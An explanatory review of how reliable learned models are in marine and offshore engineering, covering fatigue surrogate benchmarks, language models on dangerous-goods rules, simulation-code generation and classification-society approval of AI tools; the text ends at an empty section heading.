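# Reliability of machine-learning tools in marine and offshore engineering

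## Engineering decisions at sea and the learned tools used in them

Marine and offshore engineers design and maintain ships, oil and gas platforms, subsea pipelines, mooring systems and offshore wind turbines. Much of their work involves predicting things such as how hard a storm will pull on a mooring line, how many years a weld will last, or whether a pump is about to fail. They have traditionally made these predictions with equations, physical experiments and written rules. They now also use learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from hand-written rules or equations. Some learned models return a number or a label, while language models return text or computer code in reply to a written request.

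Kapa Research interviewed 314 shipowners and senior executives in May and June 2026 for its *Global Shipping Outlook 2026* (2026). About 65% of the companies were using or piloting AI, but only 7% used it extensively, and 34% had not used it at all. Kapa did not draw a random sample, so these figures are rough and have no margin of error. The respondents run ships, so the survey is weak evidence about AI use in the offices that design platforms and turbines.

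### Strength, fatigue and the cost of simulation

Wind, waves and current push on structures at sea, and a floating structure moves in response, which changes the loads on it. Engineers describe a sea state mainly by its significant wave height, which is the mean height of the highest third of the waves, and its peak period, which is the time between crests of the waves that carry the most energy. Together with wind speed, current, loading and the state of the equipment, these measures define an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which a structure or tool has to work.

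A strength check deals with the worst single load. From weather records engineers estimate a storm so severe that a worse one has perhaps a 1-in-50 or 1-in-100 chance of arriving in any given year. They calculate the largest load $F$ that this storm would put on a part and compare it with the load $R$ that the part can carry. Neither number is certain, so they multiply the load by one safety factor and divide the strength by another. The part passes if

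$$\gamma_F F \le R/\gamma_M.$$

With safety factors of 1.3 and 1.2, for example, the part must be 1.56 times as strong as it would need to be under the estimate alone. That margin allows for scatter in weather, steel and ordinary calculation. It also covers a learned model's error only if that error is small enough, and nobody knows how large the error is in untested conditions.

Fatigue is slower. Each gust or wave bends a tower a little, and over a service life of 20 to 25 years the billions of small bends can open a crack. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *FLOATBench*, calculated this damage for the towers of 22-megawatt floating wind turbines, and their steps are the usual ones. A simulation gives the bending moment at a chosen height on the tower, ten times a second. They convert the moment into stress. A procedure known as rainflow counting then breaks the irregular stress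 history into separate cycles, each with its own size. For each size, an S–N curve (stress against number of cycles, from laboratory tests on metal specimens) gives the number of cycles $N_i$ that the steel can endure. If the history contains $n_i$ cycles of that size, Miner's rule adds up the fractions of life that they use:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}.$$

The rule predicts failure when $D$ reaches 1. One of the towers, a reference design for a fixed foundation, had a calculated $D$ of about 32 at its base after 25 years on a floating platform, which implies a life of about nine months. Changing the diameter and wall thickness reduced $D$ to about 0.9.

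Engineers often express fatigue damage as a damage equivalent load, the constant load range that would cause the same damage as the real, varying load history. This load is proportional to $D^{1/m}$, where $D$ is the damage and $m$ describes the steepness of the S–N curve. Ribeiro and colleagues use $m = 3$, which means that damage grows with the cube of the load. If a tool predicts a load 10% too low, the calculated damage is therefore 27% too low and the calculated life 37% too high, so a seemingly modest error in load may be significant for the structure.

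The calculation is also slow. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated one tower at 22 wind speeds with 49 sea states each, and ran each of the 1,078 combinations six times with different random turbulence, for a total of 6,468 simulations. Each simulation covers ten minutes of operation and takes about one hour of processor time, and a designer who changes the wall thickness has to start again. Surrogate models are appealing because they learn to imitate a slow physics simulation and produce results in a fraction of the time.

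### Verification and validation

Simulators simplify the physics, so designers also test scale models in wave tanks. These tests also distort the physics, because gravity and friction forces do not shrink in the same proportion. Engineers take measurements on the finished structure last, if at all.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification is checking that a calculation or program does what its specification says, and validation is checking that it agrees with the real world well enough for its purpose. For example, if a surrogate model is specified only to imitate a simulator, reproducing the simulator's fatigue loads almost perfectly on new weather conditions is good verification. But if the simulator is wrong about a tower in the North Atlantic, the surrogate will be wrong too. To validate the surrogate's prediction, engineers must compare it with strain measurements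 from a real tower.

Mirzaei, Pazhouhan and colleagues, in *A review of artificial intelligence methodologies in marine renewable energy technologies*, rank studies by five levels of validation, from weakest to strongest: tests on simulated data, laboratory or wave-tank tests, short measurement campaigns or tests of single components, operation at one pilot site, and long operation across a wider range of conditions. They note that many of the gains in the literature come from simulations, laboratory work or short campaigns. An accuracy figure for a fault detector that has run on a wind farm's operating records therefore deserves much more trust than a similar figure for a controller that has run only in a simulated tank.

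### Who reviews the calculation

Classification societies, rather than designers, approve ships. They write technical rules for ships and offshore units and survey them against those rules. Their basic aim, according to their international association, IACS (2022), is to verify the strength of the hull and the reliability of propulsion, steering, power generation and other essential systems. The rules of the association's twelve members cover more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage, according to *International Association of Classification Societies (IACS)* by REMPEC, the marine-pollution response centre for the Mediterranean. One member, the Japanese society ClassNK, has about 2,000 staff and some 9,700 ships in its class, according to MarineLink's *C-Suite Interview* (2026) with its president.

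The legal duty to survey a ship belongs to its flag state, the country where it is registered. Under the conventions listed in *Recognized Organizations*, from the United Nations shipping agency IMO, a flag state's own officers carry out surveys, but the state may entrust the work to organisations it recognises. These are often classification societies, so the same society may check a ship against both its own rules and international law. Fixed platforms and wind turbines have no flag state, and coastal states and certification bodies fill a similar role for them.

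A class certificate attests that a vessel complies with the classification society's rules. In its guide to classification, IACS (2022) cautions against taking the certificate as a warranty of safety or seaworthiness.

Simulation already plays a large part in this review. In The Maritime Executive's *Who Rules the Future?* (2026), the chief technology officer of the American society ABS calls modelling and simulation foundational to class approval. The same article, by the marine engineer Chad Fuhrmann, says that class rules developed around steel and machinery that surveyors could test against known criteria, whereas decisions by AI are "probabilistic rather than predictable". That description is a little loose, since many learned models always return the same output for the same input. The greater difficulty is that nobody can tell from reading a fitted program how it will respond to an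 untested input. Societies therefore want assurance, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a tool is fit for a stated use. They are still working out approval schemes for learned tools.

### Five uses of learned models

Surrogate models for loads and fatigue are the learned tools closest to traditional engineering. In the *FLOATBench* setting, the surrogate predicts the damage equivalent load for a slice of the tower from seven numbers. Four describe the weather (mean wind speed, its variation, significant wave height and peak period) and three describe the slice (its height, radius and wall thickness). A designer can try hundreds of wall thicknesses in the time the simulator would take to evaluate one.

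Fault detection means using sensor readings to spot that something has broken or soon will. *Intelligent Solutions for Marine Operations* (Velasco-Gallego and Chybowski, 2026) describes a system by Jebari and colleagues for a moored vessel that produces and stores oil. When a mooring line breaks, the vessel moves differently in the same waves. One neural network detects from the motions whether any line has failed, and a second identifies which one. The crew could learn of a broken line without waiting for the next inspection. Jebari and colleagues took the motions from numerical simulations, which puts the work on the lowest step of the ladder above.

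On an unmanned survey boat, a camera and a learned model do the lookout's job. They must find, say, a small fishing boat in the image, estimate its position and pass this to the program that chooses a course under the international collision regulations. If they miss the boat, the program cannot take it into account when choosing a course.

People also use language models to answer questions about rules. Anyone who ships dangerous goods by sea has to follow the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code, which runs to hundreds of pages and includes a list of more than 3,000 entries. A freight forwarder might ask a model where on board a container of a certain chemical may go and what must be kept away from it. Answering takes more than a simple lookup, as Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous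 Goods Code Compliance*, because the answer depends on the hazard class, any subsidiary hazards, several coded columns of the list and exceptions elsewhere in the Code. Practitioners already ask such questions. NCB Hazcheck, the dangerous-goods company where most of the team work, reports a growing number of requests to check AI-generated answers. ClassNK is developing specialised AI tools and sees answering shipowners' routine questions as one use for them.

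A language model can answer from its training data alone or with the help of retrieval. With retrieval, software first searches a set of documents or the web for passages relevant to the question, and the model then uses the question and those passages to write its answer. The user gets current text and a source to check, but the answer may still be wrong. Thomas and colleagues warn that the model may misread, ignore or contradict the passages. The search may also return the wrong passage, and the model would then base its answer on it.

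The newest of the five uses is writing simulation programs. An engineer might, for example, have to plan how to lower a 65-tonne payload to the seabed on two lines. In OrcaFlex, a commercial simulator for moorings, pipelines and lifting operations, the engineer has to define how the parts connect, each line's diameter and stiffness, the weather, how fast the lines are let out and which results to extract. Xue, He and colleagues (2026), in *OceanCoder*, trained a language model to write the complete program from a plain-language description.

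### Four kinds of failure

An input is out-of-distribution when it differs in kind or range from the model's training data. A surrogate model trained only on seas with a significant wave height below 6 metres will still return a load for a 10-metre sea, and that load may be far too low without looking odd.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in any source. For example, a cargo planner might ask where drums of a solvent may be stowed and get a reply containing a stowage code that is not in the IMDG Code. Thomas and colleagues stress that a language model has no reliable internal signal of its uncertainty, so the invented code is worded as confidently as a real one.

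Outdated knowledge is a different fault from hallucination, although the wrong answers can look identical. Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing. The IMDG Code changes every two years. The current version, Amendment 42-24, became mandatory on 1 January 2026 and extended the marking rules for lithium batteries to sodium-ion batteries, so a shipper using a model with an earlier cutoff may get the answer that sodium-ion cells need no such mark. The next amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027, and both versions will be valid for a year after that. The distinction from hallucination matters because access to the current text largely prevents errors from outdated rules but only partly prevents invented ones.

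Weak physical reasoning produces output that is well formed but describes the wrong physical system. In one of Xue and colleagues' lowering tasks, an early version of their model wrote a program that ran to completion but altered the line properties, and so misjudged when the payload would touch the seabed. This may have been a copying error rather than a failure of reasoning. Other errors involve how quantities depend on one another. The water depth, end points and length of a mooring line have to fit together, but a program can specify an 80-metre line from the surface to an anchor 100 metres down without breaking any rule of the programming language.

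In all four cases, a wrong output can look just like a right one. This matters because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it (automation bias).

### Why the sea is a hard setting for learned models

Platforms seldom lose mooring lines and ships seldom break up, so a model meant to recognise these events has few real examples to learn from. Mirzaei and colleagues describe offshore failure data for wave energy as sparse. Simulation can supply the missing examples, as it did for the mooring detector, but the detector then learns from simulated failures, which may differ from real ones.

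Full-scale measurements of normal operation are also often short. Only a few grid-connected wave-energy devices supply sustained records. Offshore wind is the exception, with large stores of operating logs and monitoring signals, but Mirzaei and colleagues report continuing concern about access to them. Data for the language tools are also limited. Public examples that pair an engineering task with a correct simulation program are so scarce that the *OceanCoder* team generated 12,000 of their own from expert-designed cases. Thomas and colleagues drew their test questions from two proprietary sources.

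Data from one structure may also be of limited use for the next. An offshore structure is usually nearly unique because designers fit it to the depth, seabed and wave climate of its site, whereas a car maker can learn from thousands of identical vehicles on similar roads. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same platform, controller and moorings for all three of their towers and varied only the diameter and wall thickness, but they still tested prediction for an unfamiliar tower separately.

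Finally, mistakes are hard to correct far from shore. Thomas and colleagues describe dangerous-goods incidents at sea as nearly impossible to remedy, and the error that caused them may have been made weeks earlier on land. If a packer puts two incompatible substances in the same container, they stay together through the terminal, the loading and the voyage, and each later participant sees only their own step. Repairs to offshore structures can also be delayed, because a crew needs a suitable vessel and calm enough weather. A fault that a learned model misses in autumn may still be there in spring.

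## Four views on how far these tools can be relied on

Few people in this field claim that learned tools make no mistakes. They disagree about what should guard against mistakes: a trained person, better training for the model, a formal approval, or an established calculation whose result is final.

### A trained person approves every answer

Thomas and colleagues wrote DGEval, a test of language models on the IMDG Code. They conclude that a model may help practitioners but should not make decisions for them. They recommend that the practitioner use the model for a first lookup, check the answer against the Code or a certified compliance system, and keep the authority to approve.

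Their argument depends on where the errors fall, and would hold even if the models did well on average. The models did worst on stowage and segregation (where goods may go on the ship, and what must stay apart), which the company's experts rate among the most dangerous topics to get wrong. An average can hide this. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, but ten of the questions concern segregation and all five errors are among those ten. The model scores 95% overall but gets half the segregation questions wrong. Real queries also depend on facts that are not in the Code, such as how someone packed a particular container, which a practitioner can go and find out.

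Thomas and colleagues call human oversight "a structural requirement" and reject the idea that it is a stopgap until better models arrive. However, they say it could end if models consistently scored 100% in every operationally sensitive area, a standard that no model they tested comes near. Even a perfect score might not be enough, since they also warn that isolated questions understate the difficulty of real compliance work.

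*Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* (2024) is a case study from the technical help desk of DNV, a Norwegian classification society, where a language model drafts replies for the experts who answer customers. Paul Karam of ABS told The Maritime Executive that automation and simulation still need a foundation of human experience, because someone on a vessel can hear, smell and see signs of its condition.

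### Specialised training makes the models reliable

On this view, general models fail because they were trained on too few examples of marine engineering and without feedback on whether their engineering was right, and both problems look fixable.

Xue and colleagues make the case most carefully with OceanCoder, their model for writing simulation programs. They first trained it on verified pairs of tasks and programs. Since correct examples do not prevent new mistakes, they then ran the model's own programs in the simulator and rewarded it for those that passed engineering checks. The base model completed none of their benchmark tasks, and the trained model completed about half. To address the remaining failures, they propose training on more configurations and analysis procedures, with corresponding checks. They offer verification rather than validation, since they do not claim that a passing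 program will predict conditions in the field.

Builders of maritime language models have made bolder claims. The software company Aitomatic and Furuno, a Japanese maker of radar and sonar, developed a navigation model called Llamarine. In *Llamarine*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that maritime work needs purpose-built models because it combines specialist knowledge, safety-critical decisions and complex regulation. They took Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on 117 books, 901 research papers and Wikipedia articles, then on about 56,000 questions with answers. *From semiconductor to maritime*, an AI Alliance article promoting the model, goes further and calls general models "unusable where safety matters most" because they apply the collision regulations inconsistently despite having learned them.

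The evidence for Llamarine is weaker than these claims suggest. The developers report that it beat GPT-4o and other commercial models of the time on 1,065 questions, but 400 of those came from the same process as the training questions. The AI Alliance lists six scoring criteria (clarity, practicality, brevity, logical flow, expert tone and use of examples), none of which directly measures whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o also wrote many of the training answers, so its errors may have passed into Llamarine. The project's technical lead stresses that the model gave the same safe answer every time. Repeatable answers are useful, but they can still be wrong, and developers can get them from most language models by always selecting the most likely next word.

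Thomas and colleagues later tested Llamarine on dangerous-goods questions. It scored 35.7% on the multiple-choice section, while Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size and family, scored 36.3%. Llamarine's developers could fairly reply that they started from an older model than Llama 3.3 and trained it for navigation and broader regulation. But if the training focus explains the result, "maritime" is too wide a domain for specialised training, and each task may need its own training.

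In *MarineSparkLM-4B*, Chin (2026) reports a smaller experiment more candidly. Chin trained two separate add-ons for a 4-billion-parameter ocean science model, one on about 7,000 marine engineering documents and the other on 2,295 questions with answers. The test used 20 new questions. Each answer was scored by hand from 0 to 2 on three qualities, so the maximum for each quality is 40 points.

| Model | Accuracy | Staying on topic | Specific detail |
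|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 24 | 14 |
| Trained on documents | 1 | 28 | 22 |
| Trained on questions and answers | 8 | 40 | 31 |

Training on questions and answers kept every reply on topic and more than doubled the detail, but accuracy stayed low. Adding retrieval made little difference, with a best accuracy score of 9. For a user who does not know the subject, a model trained this way might be more dangerous than the base model, because a wrong answer is harder to recognise when it is detailed and relevant. When someone asked about a named person who was not in the training documents, the system produced a fluent biography with an invented affiliation.

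These results are only weak evidence against specialised training in general, because the model is tiny by current standards, 20 questions is a small sample, and the base model wrote the reference answers from source passages. Some questions in a companion set asked for details of a single research paper, which even a good engineer would not know from memory. Still, Chin measured accuracy separately from relevance and detail, and the gap between them is a good reason to distrust evaluations that don't measure accuracy separately.

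### A tool earns approval for a declared operating envelope

Classification societies already approve equipment that nobody can prove safe in all conditions. They approve a crane, for example, for stated loads and sea states. They could approve a machine-learning tool the same way if its maker declared its operating envelope, produced evidence covering that envelope, and specified what happens outside it.

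DNV gives the fullest argument. In its announcement of a position paper, DNV (2026) says engineers can adapt established risk-management principles to AI. Christian Agrell, who directs its AI assurance programme, says that trustworthy AI "does not require us to start from zero". The company's emphasis has shifted slightly since it launched a set of recommended practices, when DNV (2023) said that AI requires a new approach to risk.

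DNV wants a model of the whole system, including the people, hardware and surroundings, because examining the AI component alone would miss some of the risks. It wants engineers to divide the risk into manageable parts and connect each safety claim to evidence and stated assumptions. For instance, a maker might claim that a mooring detector reports a broken line within ten minutes in seas up to 6 metres. The evidence would be trials in seas up to that height, and one assumption would be that the motion sensors work. The system would also include the operator, who must act on the alarm for it to be of use.

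Other societies have made narrower statements. Patrick Ryan, chief technology officer of ABS, told The Maritime Executive that engineers can test control systems and decision algorithms in a digital environment before a vessel goes to sea. According to the same article, Korean Register is working with a Singapore defence agency on verification and validation of AI observation systems for unmanned vessels. Hayato Suga, president of ClassNK, told MarineLink that the industry must set clear directions for AI governance. The interviewer expects shipowners and manufacturers to ask societies to validate AI systems, but lists opaque decision logic, unclear accountability and legal liability as problems.

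DNV does see one large difference from ordinary equipment. Developers update models, and data and operating conditions change, so DNV considers a one-time approval insufficient. Its position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, adds that assurance methods have to work together with the routines for running and updating models. Classification societies already survey ships periodically, so this is perhaps less of a break from current practice than it sounds, but a model, unlike a hull, can change overnight.

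Describing the envelope is a harder problem. A tower-fatigue surrogate has only four weather inputs, so an engineer can plot the training data and see which conditions lie outside it. For a camera used to detect small boats, the relevant conditions include glare, spray, hull colour and the angle of the boat, and nobody has a complete list. A maker could therefore declare an envelope in good faith and still leave out a condition that causes a failure.

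### Physics and coded rules decide

Ribeiro and colleagues created the FLOATBench fatigue dataset to help people build better surrogate models. They write that surrogates can speed up early design, but that certification-grade analysis "remains required for final verification".

Part of their reason is that the dataset's fatigue figures cover only normal power production, while the standard for floating turbines lists several design load cases, which are situations a designer must analyse. Even a surrogate that reproduced those figures perfectly would leave the other cases unanalysed. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the surrogates with the best overall scores were not the best outside the training conditions.

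Screening can tolerate such errors. The full simulation should later expose any weak tower that the surrogate passes. If the surrogate rejects a good tower, the company loses money but nobody is in danger. But this holds only if the final analysis is independent of the surrogate. If engineers also use the surrogate to choose which storms to simulate, they may never simulate a storm that it wrongly rates as harmless.

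The established tool for regulations is a program in which people have written out the rules. Thomas and colleagues report that such programs are common in container shipping, where they check the classification, segregation and documents of a consignment. Researchers have also encoded the properties of substances and the segregation rules as logic, so that a computer can infer which substances must stay apart. The case for these programs is that they apply the rules consistently and people can trace how they reached a result. But someone has to revise the rules after every amendment to the Code, and the programs handle only the kinds of query their designers foresaw.

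One compromise is to have a language model turn a plain question into a structured query and leave the decision to the coded rules. The model could still make errors in translating the question. If it supplies the wrong UN number (the four-digit identifier of a dangerous substance), the rule engine will correctly apply its rules to a substance the user didn't ask about. Simulation has the same weakness, as the altered line properties in OceanCoder's lowering task showed.

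### Overlaps and commercial interests

Many of these people and organisations hold more than one of the four views. Thomas and colleagues want a human to approve each answer, but they accept a certified compliance system as a reference for that check. They also want to repeat their test whenever models change, which is similar to the continuous assurance DNV wants. Xue and colleagues put their hopes in specialised training but leave the physics to a conventional simulator. ClassNK is preparing to assess other companies' AI while building its own.

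Several holders also have something to sell:

- NCB Hazcheck, which employs six of the seven DGEval authors, sells training to dangerous-goods practitioners. It benefits if companies keep trained people in the process.
- Furuno does nearly 80% of its business in commercial ship navigation, according to the AI Alliance. Aitomatic promotes Dana, a platform for AI agents, as the next step after models such as Llamarine.
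- Classification societies earn fees from assessment and now offer AI tools themselves. DNV released RuleAgent, which searches its rules, to outside users in March 2026. ABS (2026) launched a chat tool called PLATO for its rules and statutory requirements, and it also backs a venture fund for maritime technology. Hansa's *ClassNK is rolling out AI support for shipping companies* describes a similar assistant for questions about surveys.
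- Makers of rule-based compliance software sell an alternative to the language model.

OceanCoder and FLOATBench come from university teams whose interests are less obvious. OceanCoder declares no competing interests, and FLOATBench acknowledges mainly public and foundation funding.

People with a commercial interest in a view can still be right. Thomas and colleagues reported that the best language model outscored candidates on NCB Hazcheck's own courses, a result that does not obviously promote those courses. The claims for Llamarine need more caution, because its developers designed the test that favoured it, and it showed no advantage on dangerous goods in the independent test.

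### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence could at least partly settle.

- Does accuracy on a test carry over to new conditions? Approval for an operating envelope assumes that it does within the envelope. If small changes in weather or equipment are enough to break a tool, the envelope would have to be too narrow to be useful.
- Can a model signal its own unreliability? If it can, the tool could handle routine cases and pass doubtful ones to a person or a simulator, and human approval of every answer would be wasteful.
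- Can a language model state the rule in force? The societies' search tools depend on finding the right official text. Those who prefer coded rules doubt that finding the text is enough, since the model still has to interpret it.
- Does specialised training cure physical errors? OceanCoder improved mostly on familiar tasks with changed numbers. More examples may extend this to new structures, or each new structure may need examples of its own.
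- Do human checkers catch mistakes? Approval by a trained person adds little safety if automation bias is strong.
- How much evidence is enough for approval? Thomas and colleagues ask for perfect scores before oversight can end. Structural engineers have never worked to that standard, and they accept a small chance of failure when they choose a design storm. The societies have to set a threshold somewhere in between, often for failures that have few recorded examples.

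## Load and fatigue predictions outside the training conditions

The published accuracy figure for a surrogate model describes its errors on test data that the developers chose. An engineer needs to know its errors in weather, or on a tower, that the developers never simulated. Whether the published figure is a good guide to those errors depends largely on how the developers chose the test data, and they usually choose it at random.

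### What a random test leaves out

To build a surrogate, developers run the slow simulator on a set of conditions. Each run gives them examples that pair inputs $x_i$ (such as wind speed and wave height) with the simulator's answer $y_i$ (such as a damage equivalent load). They then take a flexible function $f_\theta$ with many adjustable numbers $\theta$, and tune these numbers to make the total error small:

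$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\right)^2.$$

The training error measures accuracy only on simulated conditions. Between two simulated wind speeds, the examples on either side usually keep the function close to the right answer. Above the highest simulated wind speed there are no examples, so functions that climb, level off or fall there can all have the same training error. Some surrogate models always level off. A decision tree, for example, sorts conditions into groups and returns the average training value for each group, so it keeps returning the outermost group's value as the wind speed rises beyond the simulated range.

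Developers estimate the error by holding back some examples and testing on them. If they pick these at random from a large set, the training examples still cover the whole simulated range, including its edges, and practically every test example has training examples around it. Ribeiro and colleagues checked this on FLOATBench, which contains 19,404 simulations of three towers from the program OpenFAST. Each simulation gives a damage figure for each of 30 slices of the tower, or 582,120 figures in all. When they randomly assigned about 27% of each tower's data to training, they found no test point outside the range of the training data.

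Random splits can also overstate a surrogate's accuracy because all 30 slices in a simulation go through the same ten minutes of weather. If slice 12 is in the training data and slice 13 is in the test data, a surrogate that merely repeats the answer for the neighbouring slice will score well. To avoid this, Ribeiro and colleagues kept all the slices of a simulation together when they set aside data for tuning their surrogates.

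The paper also lists ten earlier datasets on wind-turbine fatigue. None of them separates test conditions that the training data cover from those they don't, so many of the field's accuracy figures probably reflect performance in weather similar to that in the training data.

### Testing by condition

Ribeiro and colleagues then split the same data by condition. The simulated wind speeds run from 3.5 to 24.5 metres per second in steps of one. The team kept 3.5, 10.5, 17.5 and 24.5 for testing, along with the lowest, middle and highest of the seven wave heights and the seven wave periods. That left 18 wind speeds for training, each with 16 sea states. The random split used the same amount of training data, so any difference in error comes from the choice of points.

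They labelled each test point in three steps:

1. They rescaled the variables to a common scale, measured the distance from each training point to its nearest training neighbour, and took the average as the typical spacing.
2. They measured the distance from each test point to the nearest training point. If it was at most half the typical spacing, they labelled the point "in-train". Otherwise they provisionally labelled it "interpolation".
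3. They drew an outline around the training points and relabelled any test point clearly outside it as "extrapolation".

The outline is an alpha-shape hull, which can bend inwards where there are no data. This is useful for waves because some combinations, such as very high waves with very short periods, do not occur. A convex outline, which cannot bend inwards, might include these combinations in the covered region.

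Ribeiro and colleagues labelled wind (mean speed and variability) and waves (height and period) separately as in-train, interpolation or extrapolation, which gives nine combinations. In the random split, 86% of test rows were in-train for both, and the other 14% were in-train for wind and interpolation for waves. In the split by condition, all nine combinations occurred, and 5.4% of the rows were extrapolation for both.

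For each tower they trained between 82 and 96 surrogates per split and ranked them by relative error in the damage equivalent load,

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction and $y_i$ is the simulator's answer.

| Tower | Lowest error, random split | Lowest error, split by condition | Overall winner's rank in joint extrapolation | Lowest error in joint extrapolation |
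|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23 of 95 | 5.4% |
| First redesign | 4.1% | 6.9% | 11 of 96 | 7.5% |
| Final redesign | 4.1% | 7.0% | 11 of 95 | 7.3% |

The ten best surrogates for each tower had similar errors under the random split, roughly 2–4%. Splitting by condition raised the lowest error by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

The ranking of the surrogates also changed in joint extrapolation, where both wind and waves were outside the training range. In the split by condition, a weighted blend of several surrogates ranked first overall on every tower, but it fell to 23rd, 11th and 11th place in joint extrapolation. An ordinary neural network ranked first there, despite ranking only 79th, 73rd and 69th overall. A developer who chose the blend for its overall score would have had at least about 1.5 times the error of the best surrogate in joint extrapolation.

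The network's errors of 5.4% to 7.5% in joint extrapolation are less reassuring than they look, because Ribeiro and colleagues identified it by comparing about 95 surrogates on the points they had held back. A designer with no simulations in that region could not do the same. The result is probably not due to luck alone, since the same network performed best on all three towers, although the three tests shared the same weather. Developers can still use this method by holding back the edges of their own data and choosing the surrogate that performs best there.

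Prediction error grew much more when wind conditions were outside the training range than when wave conditions were. For families of similar surrogates, the average error was 6 to 20 times as large outside the range as inside it for wind, and 1.1 to 1.4 times as large for waves. One plausible reason is that a change in wind speed also changes the rotor speed and blade angle, whereas a change in the waves leaves the turbine operating in much the same way.

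The twentyfold increase in error is surprising, because the held-out winds at the two ends were only one metre per second beyond the training data. Part of the increase may come from the measure Ribeiro and colleagues used for this comparison, the mean relative error, which averages percentage errors, weighting every point equally. Tower loads are small in a wind of 3.5 metres per second, so a small absolute error becomes a large percentage, but such light winds probably cause little fatigue damage. Because the ratio combines light and strong winds, it may overstate the problem in strong winds, where fatigue matters more.

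### A different tower

Designers also want to use surrogates on towers that nobody has simulated yet. Ribeiro and colleagues trained surrogates on two of the three towers and tested them on the third. The best surrogate had an error of 6.7% on the final redesign, 9.8% on the first redesign and 42.3% on the reference tower.

This is unsurprising given the towers' dimensions. The reference tower is 10 metres wide at the base, with a wall 66 millimetres thick. Both redesigns are 12 metres wide at the base, with walls about 120 millimetres thick, and weigh 69% to 84% more. When a surrogate is trained on the reference tower and one redesign, most of the other redesign's dimensions therefore fall between those of the two training towers, but a surrogate trained on the two redesigns has no example of a tower as slender as the reference design.

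The errors on the reference tower were also dangerous because the surrogates underestimated its loads. A designer would have judged this tower, the weakest of the three, to be stronger than it was.

Resonance may have contributed to the surrogate's error on the reference tower. That tower naturally sways about 0.34 times per second, close to the rate at which the blades pass it (about 0.35 times per second), so small pushes can build up into large movements. The redesigned towers sway at 0.54 and 0.57 times per second, well above that rate. The surrogate's inputs describe only one slice of the tower, and none gives the whole tower's natural frequency. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the error to the reference tower's distinct geometry and wider range of damage, and the benchmark does not isolate the effect of resonance.

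Models that did well in one kind of unfamiliar condition did not always do well in another. TabM, a neural network that combines several predictions, had the largest errors of any model family for unfamiliar winds but was the best surrogate when transferred to each of the redesigned towers. All three towers belong to one design family, so transfer to a different turbine or platform could well be harder.

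### Unfamiliar waves with familiar winds

Stamou, Teixeira and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Hybrid state-space and attention neural operators for nonlinear structural dynamics* (2026). Their surrogate model, DeepOJamba, imitates OpenFAST simulations of a 15-megawatt turbine in 30 metres of water. The turbine stands on a monopile, a single steel tube fixed in the seabed.

The FLOATBench surrogates turn a few summary numbers into one load, whereas DeepOJamba uses time series of the wind across the rotor and the motion of the waves to predict how eight loads on the tower, foundation and blade vary over ten minutes. Engineers can then find the peaks and count the load cycles as they would with the simulator's output. The network predicts about 41 seconds at a time and starts each stretch from its own prediction for the end of the previous one, so errors can build up.

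Stamou and colleagues ran 2,960 simulations. They used 1,803 for training, 257 for tuning, 450 for an ordinary test and 450 for a test on unseen sea states. In the training data, the peak period $T_p$ (in seconds) stayed within a band that depended on the significant wave height $H_s$ (in metres):

$$3.5\sqrt{H_s} \le T_p \le 5\sqrt{H_s} + 5,$$

with overall limits of 3 and 18 seconds. For a wave height of 4 metres, this allows periods from 7 to 15 seconds. Half of the unseen sea states had shorter periods than the band allows, which makes the waves steeper, and the other half had longer periods, typical of swell from distant storms.

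The average fatigue error rose only from 9.4% for seas within the training conditions to 9.8% for seas outside them, and the average error in peak load rose from 6.0% to 6.2%. The fatigue error was higher in long swell, at 11.4%. In steep waves it was 8.2%, lower than for seas within the training conditions.

These results are good evidence that a surrogate can stay accurate in unfamiliar waves, but the test was fairly mild. Stamou and colleagues ran the same test on four other neural networks, whose fatigue errors on familiar seas ranged from 14.6% to 30.4%. On unseen seas, one network's error fell and none rose by as much as one percentage point. Since poor surrogates were also almost unaffected, DeepOJamba's design is probably not the main reason for its stability.

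It also matters that the new sea states were unfamiliar only in their combination of wave height and period, each of which was within the overall range of the training data. The steep seas were only a little steeper than those in training. All five networks also received the waves themselves as input, and many individual waves in a ten-minute record from an unfamiliar sea state resemble waves in the training data. Such detailed input limits the overall speed-up to a factor of about ten, because someone still has to generate the wind and waves for each case.

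Most importantly, Stamou and colleagues kept the wind speeds and the angle between wind and waves within the training range. They also used the same turbulence model and control system throughout, and they say their conclusion depends on this. Their result may therefore agree with FLOATBench, where predictions worsened a lot in unfamiliar winds but only a little in unfamiliar waves. The turbines, foundations and surrogates all differ, so the agreement is only suggestive. DeepOJamba might also predict well in unfamiliar winds, but Stamou and colleagues did not test this.

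Simulations by Stamou and colleagues also show that any labelling of test points covers only the variables someone has included. They compared two cases with similar wind speeds, wave heights and periods. The waves came from almost the same direction as the wind in the first case and almost at right angles to it in the second. The typical variation in the sideways bending moment at the seabed rose from 24 to 67 meganewton-metres. FLOATBench contains only aligned wind and waves, and its surrogates have no input for direction. If an engineer used one of them for a crosswise sea, the input could fall well inside the hull of the training data and the sideways loads could still be very different.

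*Data-Driven Surrogate-Model for Real-Time Loads Prediction in Floating Wind Farms* (2026) describes a test in an operating condition deliberately made very different from the training conditions. Errors in the damage equivalent load generally stayed below 15% for the tower base, blade root, yaw bearing and one mooring connection. The developers also tried a correction, in which a second model predicts the first model's error and adjusts its output. This correction was fitted to the training conditions and, like the blend in FLOATBench, was unreliable outside them. It lost accuracy, especially for the blades, and the plain neural network held up better.

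### From a load error to a fatigue life

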